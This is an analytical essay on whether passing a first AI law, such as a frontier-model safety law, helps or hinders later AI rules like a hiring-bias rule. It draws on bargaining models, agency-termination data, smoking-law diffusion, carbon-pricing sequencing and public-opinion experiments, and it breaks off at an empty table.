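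Legislators also vote differently on a law when they know it will be hard to change. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study bargaining in which an agreement stays in force until the parties agree to replace it. Their earlier working paper uses public spending as an example. In a recession, conservatives and liberals may both want the government to spend more. But conservatives may refuse the increase because they expect liberals to veto a cut once the economy recovers. Similarly, liberals may refuse cuts in a boom because they expect conservatives to veto a later increase.

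The effect can be large. That working paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), solves an example with two players and two policies. Both players must consent to any change, and random events push their preferences in the same direction. On average both prefer the same policy, though one of them only barely. Their preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote for different policies 77% of the time. Each player defends the default they would want in a future disagreement. That makes disagreement more common, which makes the default more worth defending. If the players care enough about the future, they may never agree. The published paper finds that this can happen even when their preferences are almost identical.

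After a serious AI accident, two parties might both want mandatory testing. The party that usually prefers lighter rules could still vote against it, expecting the other party to block repeal once the danger has passed. A first law that is hard to correct later would then also be harder to pass.

In the model, requiring more people's consent makes this worse, because more people have to agree and each of them defends the default more stubbornly. The distortion disappears if a single voter is decisive in every vote, because that voter can always change the law back. A state where one party controls both chambers and the governorship is closer to that case than Congress is, so *r* should be higher in such a state.

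Making AI rules easy to tighten but hard to relax, in order to protect safety, could stop a legislature from ever adopting strict ones. Dziuda and Loeper give an example in which three voters choose between a left and a right policy, which can stand here for light and strict AI rules. When a simple majority can change policy in either direction, the left policy is in force 69% of the time. The procedure then changes so that a move to the right still needs a majority but a move back needs all three votes. If people voted only on their current preferences, the left policy's share would fall to 55%. Instead it rises to 99.96%, because a voter who might later want to return to the left will not risk leaving it.

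If a law has a sunset clause, passing it now has less effect on what the default will be later. Dickinson and Frazier want such clauses so that legislators will have to look at the evidence again. In the bargaining model, which assumes that the law expires automatically, people who would reject a permanent law may accept a temporary one. If legislators have to agree on each sunset clause, they may fight over that too, because some will want the law to last.

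Voters may reason like legislators. In the model in *Policy persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1999), voters refuse to support a policy that would be useful for a while because they expect it to outlast its usefulness.

### Companies that have adapted

Laws may persist because people adapt to them. An earlier version of that paper, Coate and Morris (1995), explains that a policy encourages its beneficiaries to act in ways that make them willing to pay more to keep it. Suppose two testing standards each require a developer to build a different laboratory for 40 units, and the developer doesn't mind which standard the legislature chooses. Once it has built a laboratory for the first standard, a switch to the second would cost it another 40. It would then spend up to 40 on lobbying against the switch, even if it never liked the original law and the second standard were better for everyone else.

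This also limits what a sunset clause can do. If companies have adapted by the time a law expires, they may lobby for its renewal, though they have to win a vote instead of blocking one. Companies that expect the law to lapse may also invest less in complying with it.

Companies can also try to shape the law before it settles. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a short chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, describes regulation of a new technology as a race. Policymakers need time to learn what the technology does, mostly by watching people use it. But as use grows, so does the industry's political power. By the time policymakers know what the right rules are, the industry may be able to block them. Its power will depend on how many votes it can deliver and where, how much money it has, and how sympathetic the public finds it. Callander mentions the cryptocurrency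 industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

The first companies to enter a market also tend to be the first to get involved in politics. They can lobby for technical standards that fit their own approach, which gives new companies a reason to copy that approach so that nobody can use the standards against them. If this holds for AI, a safety standard written around today's leading models could discourage research on other kinds of AI. It could also make a later rule harder to pass if that rule needed a different standard.

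Both sides can use Callander's argument. Companies will defend rules they have helped to write, which is a reason for *r* to be low. But the industry keeps growing while a legislature waits, so *s* falls as well. If *s* were 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the example above, waiting would be worth 67 instead of 80, and passing the flawed law would be at least as good with *r* as low as 0.07. Callander suggests that legislatures, rather than wait, give authority over AI to an independent agency early, preferably a new one that the industry has not yet captured, or separate the parts of the industry that have the most money from the parts that employ the most people.

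### The value of waiting

The strongest case for delay comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Development can't be undone, but people who wait may learn the area's value and can still build later. Preservation is therefore worth more than today's best estimate alone would suggest, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the difference quasi-option value. According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn.

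Suppose an irreversible AI rule is equally likely to do good worth 3 a year or harm worth 2 a year, forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the good is worth 60 and the harm −40, so passing the rule now is worth 10 on average. If the legislature will learn within a year whether the rule is good or harmful, it can wait and pass the rule only if it is good. Waiting is then worth about 28.6 on average (half of 60, discounted by one year), nearly three times as much as passing the rule now.

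If the legislature can repeal the rule at no cost, it can pass the rule, observe its effects for a year and repeal it if it does harm. That option is worth about 29, slightly more than waiting. Waiting was better almost entirely because we assumed the legislature could not undo a mistake. According to the OECD guide, a policy can impose irreversible costs as well as prevent irreversible damage. Such costs arise, for example, when people buy equipment that has only one use. The cost of a compliance system for a badly designed rule could also be unrecoverable, even if the legislature repeals the rule.

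The third condition, learning, is the weakest point in the case for waiting on AI law. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever anyone decided about the land. Some information about AI arrives that way, from research and accidents. But a regulator may never see a company's internal test results unless a law requires the company to report them. If the legislature in the example can learn only by passing the rule, it learns nothing by waiting a year, and an average value of 10 now is better than the same value a year later.

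Quasi-option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice leaves more options open. It supports delay if the law could cause irreversible harm, but it also supports acting early if the technology could.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should hold off on detailed AI restrictions but start preparing to regulate now. They agree that regulatory regimes are hard to change and that governments are bad at predicting technology. But recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have to regulate in a hurry and do it badly. They want governments to begin with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing and much better hiring, all of which they expect to burden companies little. They estimate that one federal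 reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

In the pass-or-wait model, a law like this has a small *v* but raises *r*. It prevents few harms directly, but it gives later legislators more knowledge and staff who can carry out their decisions. Its mistakes should also do less damage, since a badly worded reporting duty wastes some staff time, while a badly designed ban could stop useful research.

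Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but the threshold would still have quickly become outdated. Changing it would have taken a new bill, while an agency could have updated a definition faster. However, legislators had probably added the cost threshold to reassure small companies that the law would not apply to them, and fixing such limits in the text can help win the votes a law needs.

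They make a similar argument about preemption. They would prefer Congress to displace state laws on a subject only once it has decided how to regulate that subject itself. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would remove the states' options without creating federal ones, and Congress would be unlikely to pass federal rules soon afterwards or repeal the ban, since only 27 bills became law in 2023.

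The main objection to their strategy is that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that this could happen, and rely on supervision by elected officials and the modest scope of the agency's early powers to guard against it. Critics who raise this objection, like the companies that made the slippery-slope case against SB 53, agree that a first step makes later rules easier, but see that as a drawback. Capacity also keeps options open only if somebody funds it. A regulator without staff or legal authority may leave a government no better prepared than it would be without one.

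### Delegation when conditions change

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) explains why legislators who cannot agree on a rule might still agree to let an agency make one. Its model has two periods, and a new law needs the consent of legislators on both sides of the middle. Conditions change between the periods, so the same legal text produces a different result. A computing threshold that covers ten companies one year might cover two or fifty the next.

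The paper's 2012 version illustrates this with an example in which the strictness of regulation is measured on a scale. One legislator wants 0, another wants 2, and the present law produces 1.5. Next year the result will move up or down by half a point, with equal probability. Each legislator's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the result and what they want, so doubling the distance quadruples the dissatisfaction.

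Both legislators would do better if they could commit now to bringing the result back to 1.5 after the change, but neither can rely on the other's promise. If the result rises to 2, the stricter legislator has exactly what they want and will veto the correction. If it falls to 1, the more lenient one will veto it. They can solve this by giving the decision to an agency that prefers 1.5 and will adjust the rule whenever the result moves. Over the two years, the lenient legislator's expected dissatisfaction falls from 4.75 to 4.5 and the stricter one's falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The legislators' vetoes also protect the agency, because neither can take the power back without the other's consent.

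The agreement depends on who runs the agency. In this example, both legislators accept it only if the agency wants a result between about 1.39 and 1.54, a narrow range given that they are 2 points apart. Larger changes in conditions widen the range because both have more to lose from leaving the law alone, so fast progress in AI may make legislators more willing to delegate. They agree before they know which way conditions will move. Afterwards, whoever has gained from the change has no reason to give up the advantage. This is an argument for putting rulemaking powers in the first law instead of leaving them for a later amendment.

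In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the legislator who controls the agenda can use the prospect of change to get a better deal at others' expense, so the agency usually ends up with too little freedom to remove all the fluctuations. In the model, the agency also adjusts the rule at once and keeps the same preferences. A real AI agency would have to go through the slow rulemaking process that Dickinson describes and may then lose in court, and a new president may appoint people who want something quite different.

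Agencies also have their own incentives. Dickinson uses the US Food and Drug Administration as an example. The public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices people who suffered because it delayed a useful one, so its staff have reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator could face similar pressure. Legislators who expect this might refuse to delegate, even if they would accept the rules a neutral agency would make.

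Even without an agency, a legislature can reduce the need to correct a law later by writing a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and leaving judges to apply it. Dickinson thinks a standard suits changing technology better than a precise rule, though companies find it harder to know in advance what the law requires. General wording doesn't always keep up with technology, however. Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 without favouring any technology, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes that it had not foreseen.

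Delegation helps the bias and energy rules only if the first law gives the agency power over more than frontier models. That wider power would give more people a reason to oppose the first law.

### Spent effort and reassurance

A first law also takes political effort that its supporters could have put into something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coalition can put 100 units of effort into a legislative session, and that a frontier law needs 70 and the bias rule 40. The coalition can pass only one of them unless the frontier law reduces the effort the bias rule needs by at least 10 units, through a shared regulator or reusable definitions. Otherwise, if the frontier law goes first, the bias rule has to wait for another session, when the coalition may be weaker.

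If civil rights groups campaign for the bias rule and safety groups for the frontier law, they draw on different money and volunteers, but they still compete for committee hearings and votes, which a legislature cannot easily increase. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount of political capital on building capacity. Even if that would be justified, legislators have other problems, and a long fight over one AI law may leave them reluctant to begin another.

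The first law may also persuade people that the government has dealt with AI. Suppose 55% of voters would support the bias rule if no AI law existed, and a tenth of those supporters lose interest once a frontier law passes. Support falls to 49.5%, and the rule loses its majority. These voters now think the matter is less urgent, though they haven't become hostile to regulation. Volokh's attitude-altering mechanism would allow for this if they took the law as a sign that the authorities had things under control.

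This effect should be stronger the more closely people connect the two rules. Someone with a general unease about AI might stop worrying when a law with "AI safety" in its title passes, even though it does nothing about hiring. Someone whose electricity bill has risen because of a nearby data centre is unlikely to think the law has solved their problem. Legislators may point to the first law when asked to support a second, whether or not they believe the first was enough. If the first law has reduced the problem, though, weaker demand for another is reasonable. A serious accident could quickly make people worried again, but probably about the danger that caused it, which might add little support for the hiring-bias rule.

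## Statistical studies of laws, agencies and sequences of policies

In the pass-or-wait model, a flawed law is worth passing if legislatures replace such laws quickly enough. People disagree about which laws are flawed, so nobody can count these replacements directly. Political scientists have instead counted how often governments end agencies and studied which laws Congress amends. They have also tested whether places that adopt one policy are more likely to adopt another, which is closer to what the first-step view claims.

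### How long agencies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of the 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been abolished by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's own text gives 62%. Lewis was testing the assumption, often made by writers on American politics, that federal agencies last indefinitely. The data came from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of agencies abolished since 1933, and excluded advisory boards and research institutions.

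An earlier study by Kaufman pointed the other way, finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. But Kaufman counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years. Collecting examples of long-lasting laws from memory risks the same mistake, because a statute that Congress soon replaced is less likely to come to mind.

Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, one for each year that each agency was in the sample. Dividing the 251 endings by that number gives a rate of 3.8% a year. A broad AI law would create its regulator by statute, however, and Lewis found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The overall rate is an average of the two groups, so if they differ in no other way, the rate for statutory agencies must lie between 1.9% and 3.8%. Where it lies depends on how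 much of the sample they make up. If the yearly rate is constant, a new agency's chance of ending is as follows:

| Agencies | Yearly rate | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies in the sample | 3.8% | 18% | 32% |
| Statutory agencies, if they account for half of the agency-years | 2.6% | 12% | 23% |
| Statutory agencies, if they account for very few of the agency-years | 1.9% | 9% | 18% |

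A constant rate is a simplification. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians end an agency only after learning about it, so the risk should rise and then fall as the agency ages. If that learning takes several years, the five-year figures are too high. The sample also includes agencies that Congress or the president meant to be temporary. Their risk of being ended was more than three times that of otherwise similar agencies, so this too is a reason to expect a permanent regulator to last longer than the first row's estimate.

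An agency's work can continue after the agency itself is gone. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its staff and most of its functions. Abolishing a regulator may therefore not free companies from its rules, because another agency may enforce them.

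A legislature that wants to add a bias rule ten years after a frontier law can save on set-up costs only if there is still a regulator to use. On the figures above, the original agency would have a 68% to 82% chance of surviving that long. Even if it were abolished, its staff and powers might survive elsewhere.

Lewis was mainly interested in why agencies end. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. It more than tripled when control of both branches switched from one party to the other.

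These estimates come from a Cox model, a method for comparing risks without assuming how they change with age. The main weakness here is that Lewis had data on who held power but not on how well each agency worked. Some agencies that ended after an election may have ended because they failed, rather than because of the election. Lewis answers that the parties rarely agree on what counts as failure or what to do about it. For example, when Congress investigated lending by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1950 and 1951, both parties objected to outside influence on its loans, but most Democrats wanted to reorganise it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

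If Lewis is right, the termination rate reflects how often an agency's opponents win power more than how often governments correct mistakes. We therefore can't simply use it in the pass-or-wait model as the rate at which good laws replace flawed ones. A newly elected majority might abolish a useful AI regulator and keep a badly designed one because it likes the results.

### Which laws Congress amends

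A legislature can also correct a law while leaving its agency in place. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why some significant laws passed by Congress keep their original form while others change soon after passage. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. The chance of amendment depended particularly on whether different parties controlled the branches of government when the law passed, and on how far the House and the Senate disagreed ideologically at that time. It also depended on later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself.

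A report on a follow-up project, reproduced by Grantome from US National Science Foundation records, likewise found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government. This can be reconciled with Dziuda and Loeper's bargaining model, which implies that a party in full control can correct its laws more easily, because such a party can also write the law it wants in the first place and so has less to change afterwards. A compromise leaves people on both sides with provisions they would like to change.

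This evidence suggests that a federal AI law that needed votes from both parties would be more open to amendment than one passed by a single party. That is somewhat encouraging for people who want to add a bias rule later, but Maltzman and Shipan counted changes that weakened laws as well as changes that strengthened them, and an amendment could also remove a duty. If Congress tends to deal with different subjects under divided government, that could also explain some of the difference in how long the laws last.

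Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, gives a reason to doubt that older patterns still hold. Merrill describes many of the most important US legal texts as very hard to amend and argues that political polarisation is making the problem worse. These texts include framework statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act and the Sherman Antitrust Act, which set general rules for a whole field. A broad AI law would resemble those statutes more than it would an average act of Congress.

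Polarisation may have the opposite effect on agencies. When Lewis replaced party labels with scores for politicians' ideology, a large ideological change in the presidency since an agency was created raised its risk of termination by 46% compared with a small one. As the parties move apart, each change of power brings a larger ideological change. An AI regulator might then be in greater danger whenever one party wins the presidency and both houses of Congress, while Congress finds it harder to improve the statute.

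*Constructing Congressional Activity* (Ryan, 2018) more directly supports the first-step view. Ryan argues that majority parties prefer to return to policy areas where Congress has already legislated, because they are less uncertain there about a bill's costs and electoral rewards. The study used error-correction models, which separate temporary movements in a series from its return to a long-run level, and found that passing legislation, even an important bill, promoted further policymaking in the same area.

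The finding applies to policy areas, not to particular sequences of rules. New policymaking in an area could extend the earlier law, repair it or cut it back. The effect also depends on which area a new rule falls into. Members of Congress might see a bias rule for hiring software as another AI bill or as a civil rights bill that mentions software. If they see it as a civil rights bill, experience with a frontier law would reduce their uncertainty much less. Voters' lasting concern about a subject can also lead to a series of laws on it without any one law causing the next.

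### Local smoking bans and state laws

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, asked whether smoking laws in American cities made similar state laws more or less likely. In their view, local laws could help state laws pass by giving state politicians a tested idea and showing that it was popular (the "snowball effect"). But local laws could also make state laws less likely if the people who most wanted a law got it in their own city and stopped campaigning (the "pressure valve effect").

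Shipan and Volden studied all 50 states and every city of more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. In that period, 40 states restricted smoking in government buildings, 32 restricted it in restaurants, and 31 limited the sale of single cigarettes and opened packs, mainly to make cigarettes harder for young people to buy. For each type of law, they calculated the share of a state's population living in cities that already had a local version. They then estimated how this share affected the state's chance of adopting its own law in a given year, dropping each state from the data once it had adopted one. This gave them 2,256 observations.

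On average, local laws had a slightly negative effect that was not statistically significant. Shipan and Volden had expected no clear average effect because the two effects could cancel out. They then examined the conditions that might favour one over the other.

The result depended partly on how professional the state legislature was. A professional legislature has well-paid members, large staffs and long sessions. In states with this kind of legislature, local laws tended to build pressure for a state law. Members have time to study what cities have done, and more of them hope to win higher office, so they look for policies that will appeal beyond their own district. They are also better able to deal with the side effects of local laws. For example, a restaurant owner in a city with a smoking ban may fear losing customers to the next town, and a statewide ban removes that fear. Part-time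 legislators with few staff were more likely to conclude that cities had dealt with the problem and to spend their limited time on something else.

The strength of health organisations in the state capital also mattered. Strong organisations could use local laws as evidence. In New York, for instance, policymakers were reassured that restaurants in areas with local bans had not collapsed and that no smokers had been jailed. Where these organisations were weak, local campaigners won in their own city but nobody took the campaign to the state level.

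For AI, the closest parallel to a strong health lobby would be a well-organised group that wants the bias rule and can point to the frontier law as proof that regulation can work. The pressure valve may work differently, though, because a city smoking ban satisfied people who wanted a smoking ban, while a frontier law might satisfy people who worry about catastrophe but give nothing to civil rights groups that want bias audits. Those groups would have as much reason to campaign as before, although busy legislators might listen to them less.

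Debate in Congress can discourage states from passing their own laws, even before Congress passes anything. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarises a 2015 study by McCann, Shipan and Volden, which found that national discussion of a policy made a state law less likely in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies. Legislators there may have hoped that Congress would deal with the issue for them. Long congressional debates about AI could have a similar effect on states with less professional legislatures.

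*Bottom-Up Federalism* contains two further results that are closer to the order of laws the first-step view describes. One concerns the Synar Amendment, which Congress passed in 1992. It required states to have effective bans on selling cigarettes to minors or risk losing federal grants for treating drug abuse. Shipan and Volden found evidence that states responded by passing narrower laws on single cigarettes and opened packs. The evidence is weak because their variable only distinguishes the years before 1993 from the years after, so anything else that turned states against youth smoking around 1993 would look like an effect of the amendment.

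Shipan and Volden report the other result in a footnote. States that had already passed one or both of the other types of smoking law were less likely to pass the next, though only in some versions of the analysis. They do not pursue the point. But the result concerns laws passed by the same legislature on the same broad subject, so it is more relevant to the first-step view than the effect of city ordinances is. It is consistent with the idea that a first law uses up effort or reassures people.

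Laws in other states had a much clearer effect than laws in the state's own cities. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a smoking law raised the odds of adoption in a given year by 59%, which would increase a 5% chance to nearly 8%. A neighbouring state's law can provide information and remove fears about competition, but it cannot satisfy a state's own demand for a law. A frontier AI law might therefore help similar laws pass in other states more than it helps the next AI law pass in its own state.

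### Climate policies before carbon pricing

Economists generally regard a carbon price, which makes emitters pay for greenhouse gases through a tax or a market in permits, as the most efficient climate policy. But it is unpopular because it raises energy prices and worries industries that compete with foreign firms. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined whether countries had adopted other climate policies before a carbon price. Research subsidies, for example, can make clean technology cheaper, so a later carbon price costs households less. Grants can build up green industries that then lobby for stronger policies.

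One study used a database of climate policies in the G20 economies and other large emitters, including 15 countries that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. It sorted the policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies, public information and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. For every pair of types, it counted how often one came before the other, then combined these comparisons into a sequence. Carbon pricing came last overall, and in 12 of the 15 countries it came after all seven other types. The version published in *Nature Climate Change*, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, describes sequences leading to carbon pricing as a consistent pattern.

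This sequence runs mostly from narrow to broad. Countries began with efficiency standards for appliances or subsidies for renewable power, and only later put a price on emissions across large parts of the economy. It resembles the sentence by Tokson and colleagues in which rules on present harms come first, and offers little support for starting with a broad law. One partial exception is what the researchers call "policy support", which includes national climate strategies and emissions targets and also tended to come early. Governments evidently found it easy to announce a broad aim before they adopted a broad measure that imposed costs.

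The timing alone does not show that the early policies helped. Carbon pricing would tend to come late even if countries adopted policies in random order, because each of the other types contains more kinds of policy. If a country will eventually adopt ten kinds of regulation and two kinds of carbon price in random order, the chance that it adopts a regulation first is ten in twelve, or 83%, even though the regulations do not make a carbon price easier to adopt.

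Linsenmeier and colleagues compared countries that adopted a carbon price with countries that did not. They scored each country from 0 to 48 by how many combinations of policy type and sector it had used. They then paired each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had no carbon price by the year of adoption, and repeated the pairing 1,000 times. The adopters scored about 11 points higher on average, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers accounted for national characteristics such as income, education and fossil fuel reserves, the association between the score and adoption became weaker and less statistically significant. They concluded that at least part of the association came from characteristics that influenced both.

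The sample is also small. Five of the 15 countries (Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain) got their carbon price in the same year through the European Union's emissions trading system, so the data contain closer to 11 separate decisions than 15. The researchers also left out several pioneers of carbon pricing, including Finland, Sweden and Norway, because of gaps in the database. Those are the countries most likely to have adopted a carbon price before many other policies.

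Linsenmeier and colleagues also acknowledge that a government already planning a carbon price may pass subsidies first to soften its effects. The plan for the later policy would then be the reason for the earlier one. Similarly, a legislature that had already decided on a whole programme of AI rules might start with the frontier law because it was ready first.

Later adopters also seem to have needed less preparation. When the researchers controlled for national characteristics, countries that introduced carbon prices more recently had fewer other policies in place at the time. Cheaper clean technology and the example of other countries may have reduced the need for earlier domestic policies. Countries with more policies in place also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result was less robust.

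### When the same places want both rules

Studies of whether one policy leads to another are all prone to confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. A place that passes one rule usually has voters, politicians or interest groups who favor that kind of regulation, and they would probably have wanted the next rule anyway.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 legislatures are eager to regulate AI and 100 are reluctant. Eighty of the eager legislatures and 20 of the reluctant ones pass a frontier law. Half of the eager legislatures and a tenth of the reluctant ones pass the bias rule within five years, whether or not they have a frontier law. Among the 100 legislatures with a frontier law, 42 will pass the bias rule (half of 80, plus a tenth of 20). Among the 100 without one, only 18 will. Comparing 42% with 18%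 might suggest that the frontier law more than doubled the chance of a bias rule, even though it had no effect.

The same comparison can even hide harm. Suppose instead that a frontier law makes every legislature one fifth less likely to pass the bias rule, perhaps because it reassures people. The bias rule then passes in about 34% of the places with a frontier law and still in only 18% of those without. Judged by these raw figures, the frontier law still seems to help, even though the narrow rule is less likely with the broad law (*p*₁) than without it (*p*₀) in every legislature.

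Researchers try to deal with this by comparing places that are similar in other respects. Shipan and Volden accounted for the number of smokers, tobacco production, the strength of lobbies on both sides and the ideology of the state government. They warn that studies of this kind often leave out factors that influence both local and state laws, and that this is a serious problem. No list of factors includes everything that makes a legislature eager to regulate, and whatever is missing will usually make the first law look more helpful than it was.

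That affects how much weight the smoking results deserve. If unmeasured enthusiasm for smoking laws pushed Shipan and Volden's estimates upward, earlier laws could have relieved pressure for later ones even though the estimated average effect is zero. The negative relationship in the footnote about earlier state laws also becomes more interesting, because enthusiasm would produce a positive one. The positive results of Ryan and of Linsenmeier and colleagues are easier to explain away, because similar enthusiasm could have produced them.

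One way a study of American AI laws could reduce the problem is to compare how often narrow AI bills passed in each state before and after its broad law, and then check whether the increase was larger than in states without such a law over the same years. This removes the effect of any difference in eagerness between states that stays constant. It doesn't help if a state was becoming more worried about AI when it passed the broad law, just as Princeton was becoming less tolerant of smoking.

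Researchers could also compare states where a broad AI bill barely passed with states where one barely failed, since luck played a larger part in those outcomes. With 50 states, there may never be many such cases. A state where a bill failed may also pass another one soon afterward, which cuts the comparison short. California's legislature passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so a comparison based on that veto would cover only a year.

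An easier check is to look at a law that an AI statute could not plausibly make easier to pass but that the same voters tend to like, such as a ban on plastic bags. If having a frontier AI law raised a state's likelihood of passing the bag ban about as much as its likelihood of passing the bias rule, a general taste for regulation would be the better explanation. If only the bias rule became more likely, the result would support the first-step view under a stricter test than any of these studies has used.

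## Experiments on whether one policy changes support for another

Legislatures that favor one rule tend to favor the next, so a second law following a first doesn't show that the first helped it pass. Experiments can get around this problem. A researcher picks participants at random to read about a first policy, then asks all participants about a second. With enough participants, the two groups start out much alike, so any difference in their answers probably comes from what they read. But most participants are members of the public answering questions online rather than legislators passing laws.

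### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 it became common to worry that talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or does comparable damage, distracts from present harms. Grunewald (2023) collected examples in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and "legislative attention". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises a *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If such talk does distract from present harms, a frontier law won by warning of catastrophe could hurt the chances of the bias rule for hiring software, though Tokson and colleagues expect the opposite.

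*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

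The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harm. That rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses.

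One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. When the question was repeated in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 for that rise, so the earlier fall was probably due to chance or overestimated.

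Five headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage, and talk of existential risk could also distract institutions rather than individuals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that these experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether such talk affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

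A much smaller experiment measured support for policy directly. In October 2023 Friedrich surveyed 82 students for a four-week course project. Students who answered questions about AI safety before questions about AI bias gave more support to policies against bias (a coefficient of 0.23). Asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety policies. Friedrich tested three outcomes (how serious the problem seemed, support for policy and support for research funding) in both directions. With six independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four, so the result is only a hint that the two concerns reinforce each other. Neither this experiment nor the larger study found that worry about catastrophe clearly reduced worry about bias.

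In December 2023, Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to test, outside the laboratory, whether interest in existential risk distracts people from other topics. The analysis covered 14 such topics and controlled for interest in AI generally. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of them. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches for copyright (by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest) and slightly reduce searches for "AI ethics". It seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp, calls this weak evidence because other causes could explain all the trends.

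Two of Grunewald's other observations are closer to lawmaking. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Both happened in the first year of heavy publicity, before any frontier law existed.

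### When a small step weakens support for a larger one

Crowding out happens when one action makes people less willing to support another. Most experiments on it concern climate change. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a popular campaign called *setsuden* asked people to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people in Japan. Half read about the campaign and ticked off what they had done to save electricity. The others read about it without a checklist, or read nothing. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, people who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions and ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

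In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel argues that support falls because thinking about household efforts gives people the impression that enough progress has been made. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) also found crowding out in New Zealand agriculture, after asking respondents to think about low-cost ways of reducing emissions. Scientific American mentions other studies that found the reverse, in which people who saved energy were also more likely to share rides, recycle and save water.

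These participants were thinking about their own actions. Someone who gave up air-conditioning may feel entitled to refuse a tax, but few people will feel they have made a sacrifice because their legislature passed a frontier AI law. People could still conclude that the problem is being dealt with.

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments that paired a stronger policy with a weaker one. One pair was a carbon tax of $40 per ton and a "nudge", a measure that steers people without restricting their choice. The nudge would require electricity companies to put customers on a green energy plan unless they opted out. Some participants could choose the tax or nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments everyone decided on both policies, but the order varied. Another pair was an expansion of Social Security,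 the US public pension, and a nudge that enrolled workers in a workplace pension.

| Participants | Stronger policy | Support when it was alone or first | Support when the nudge was also available or came first |
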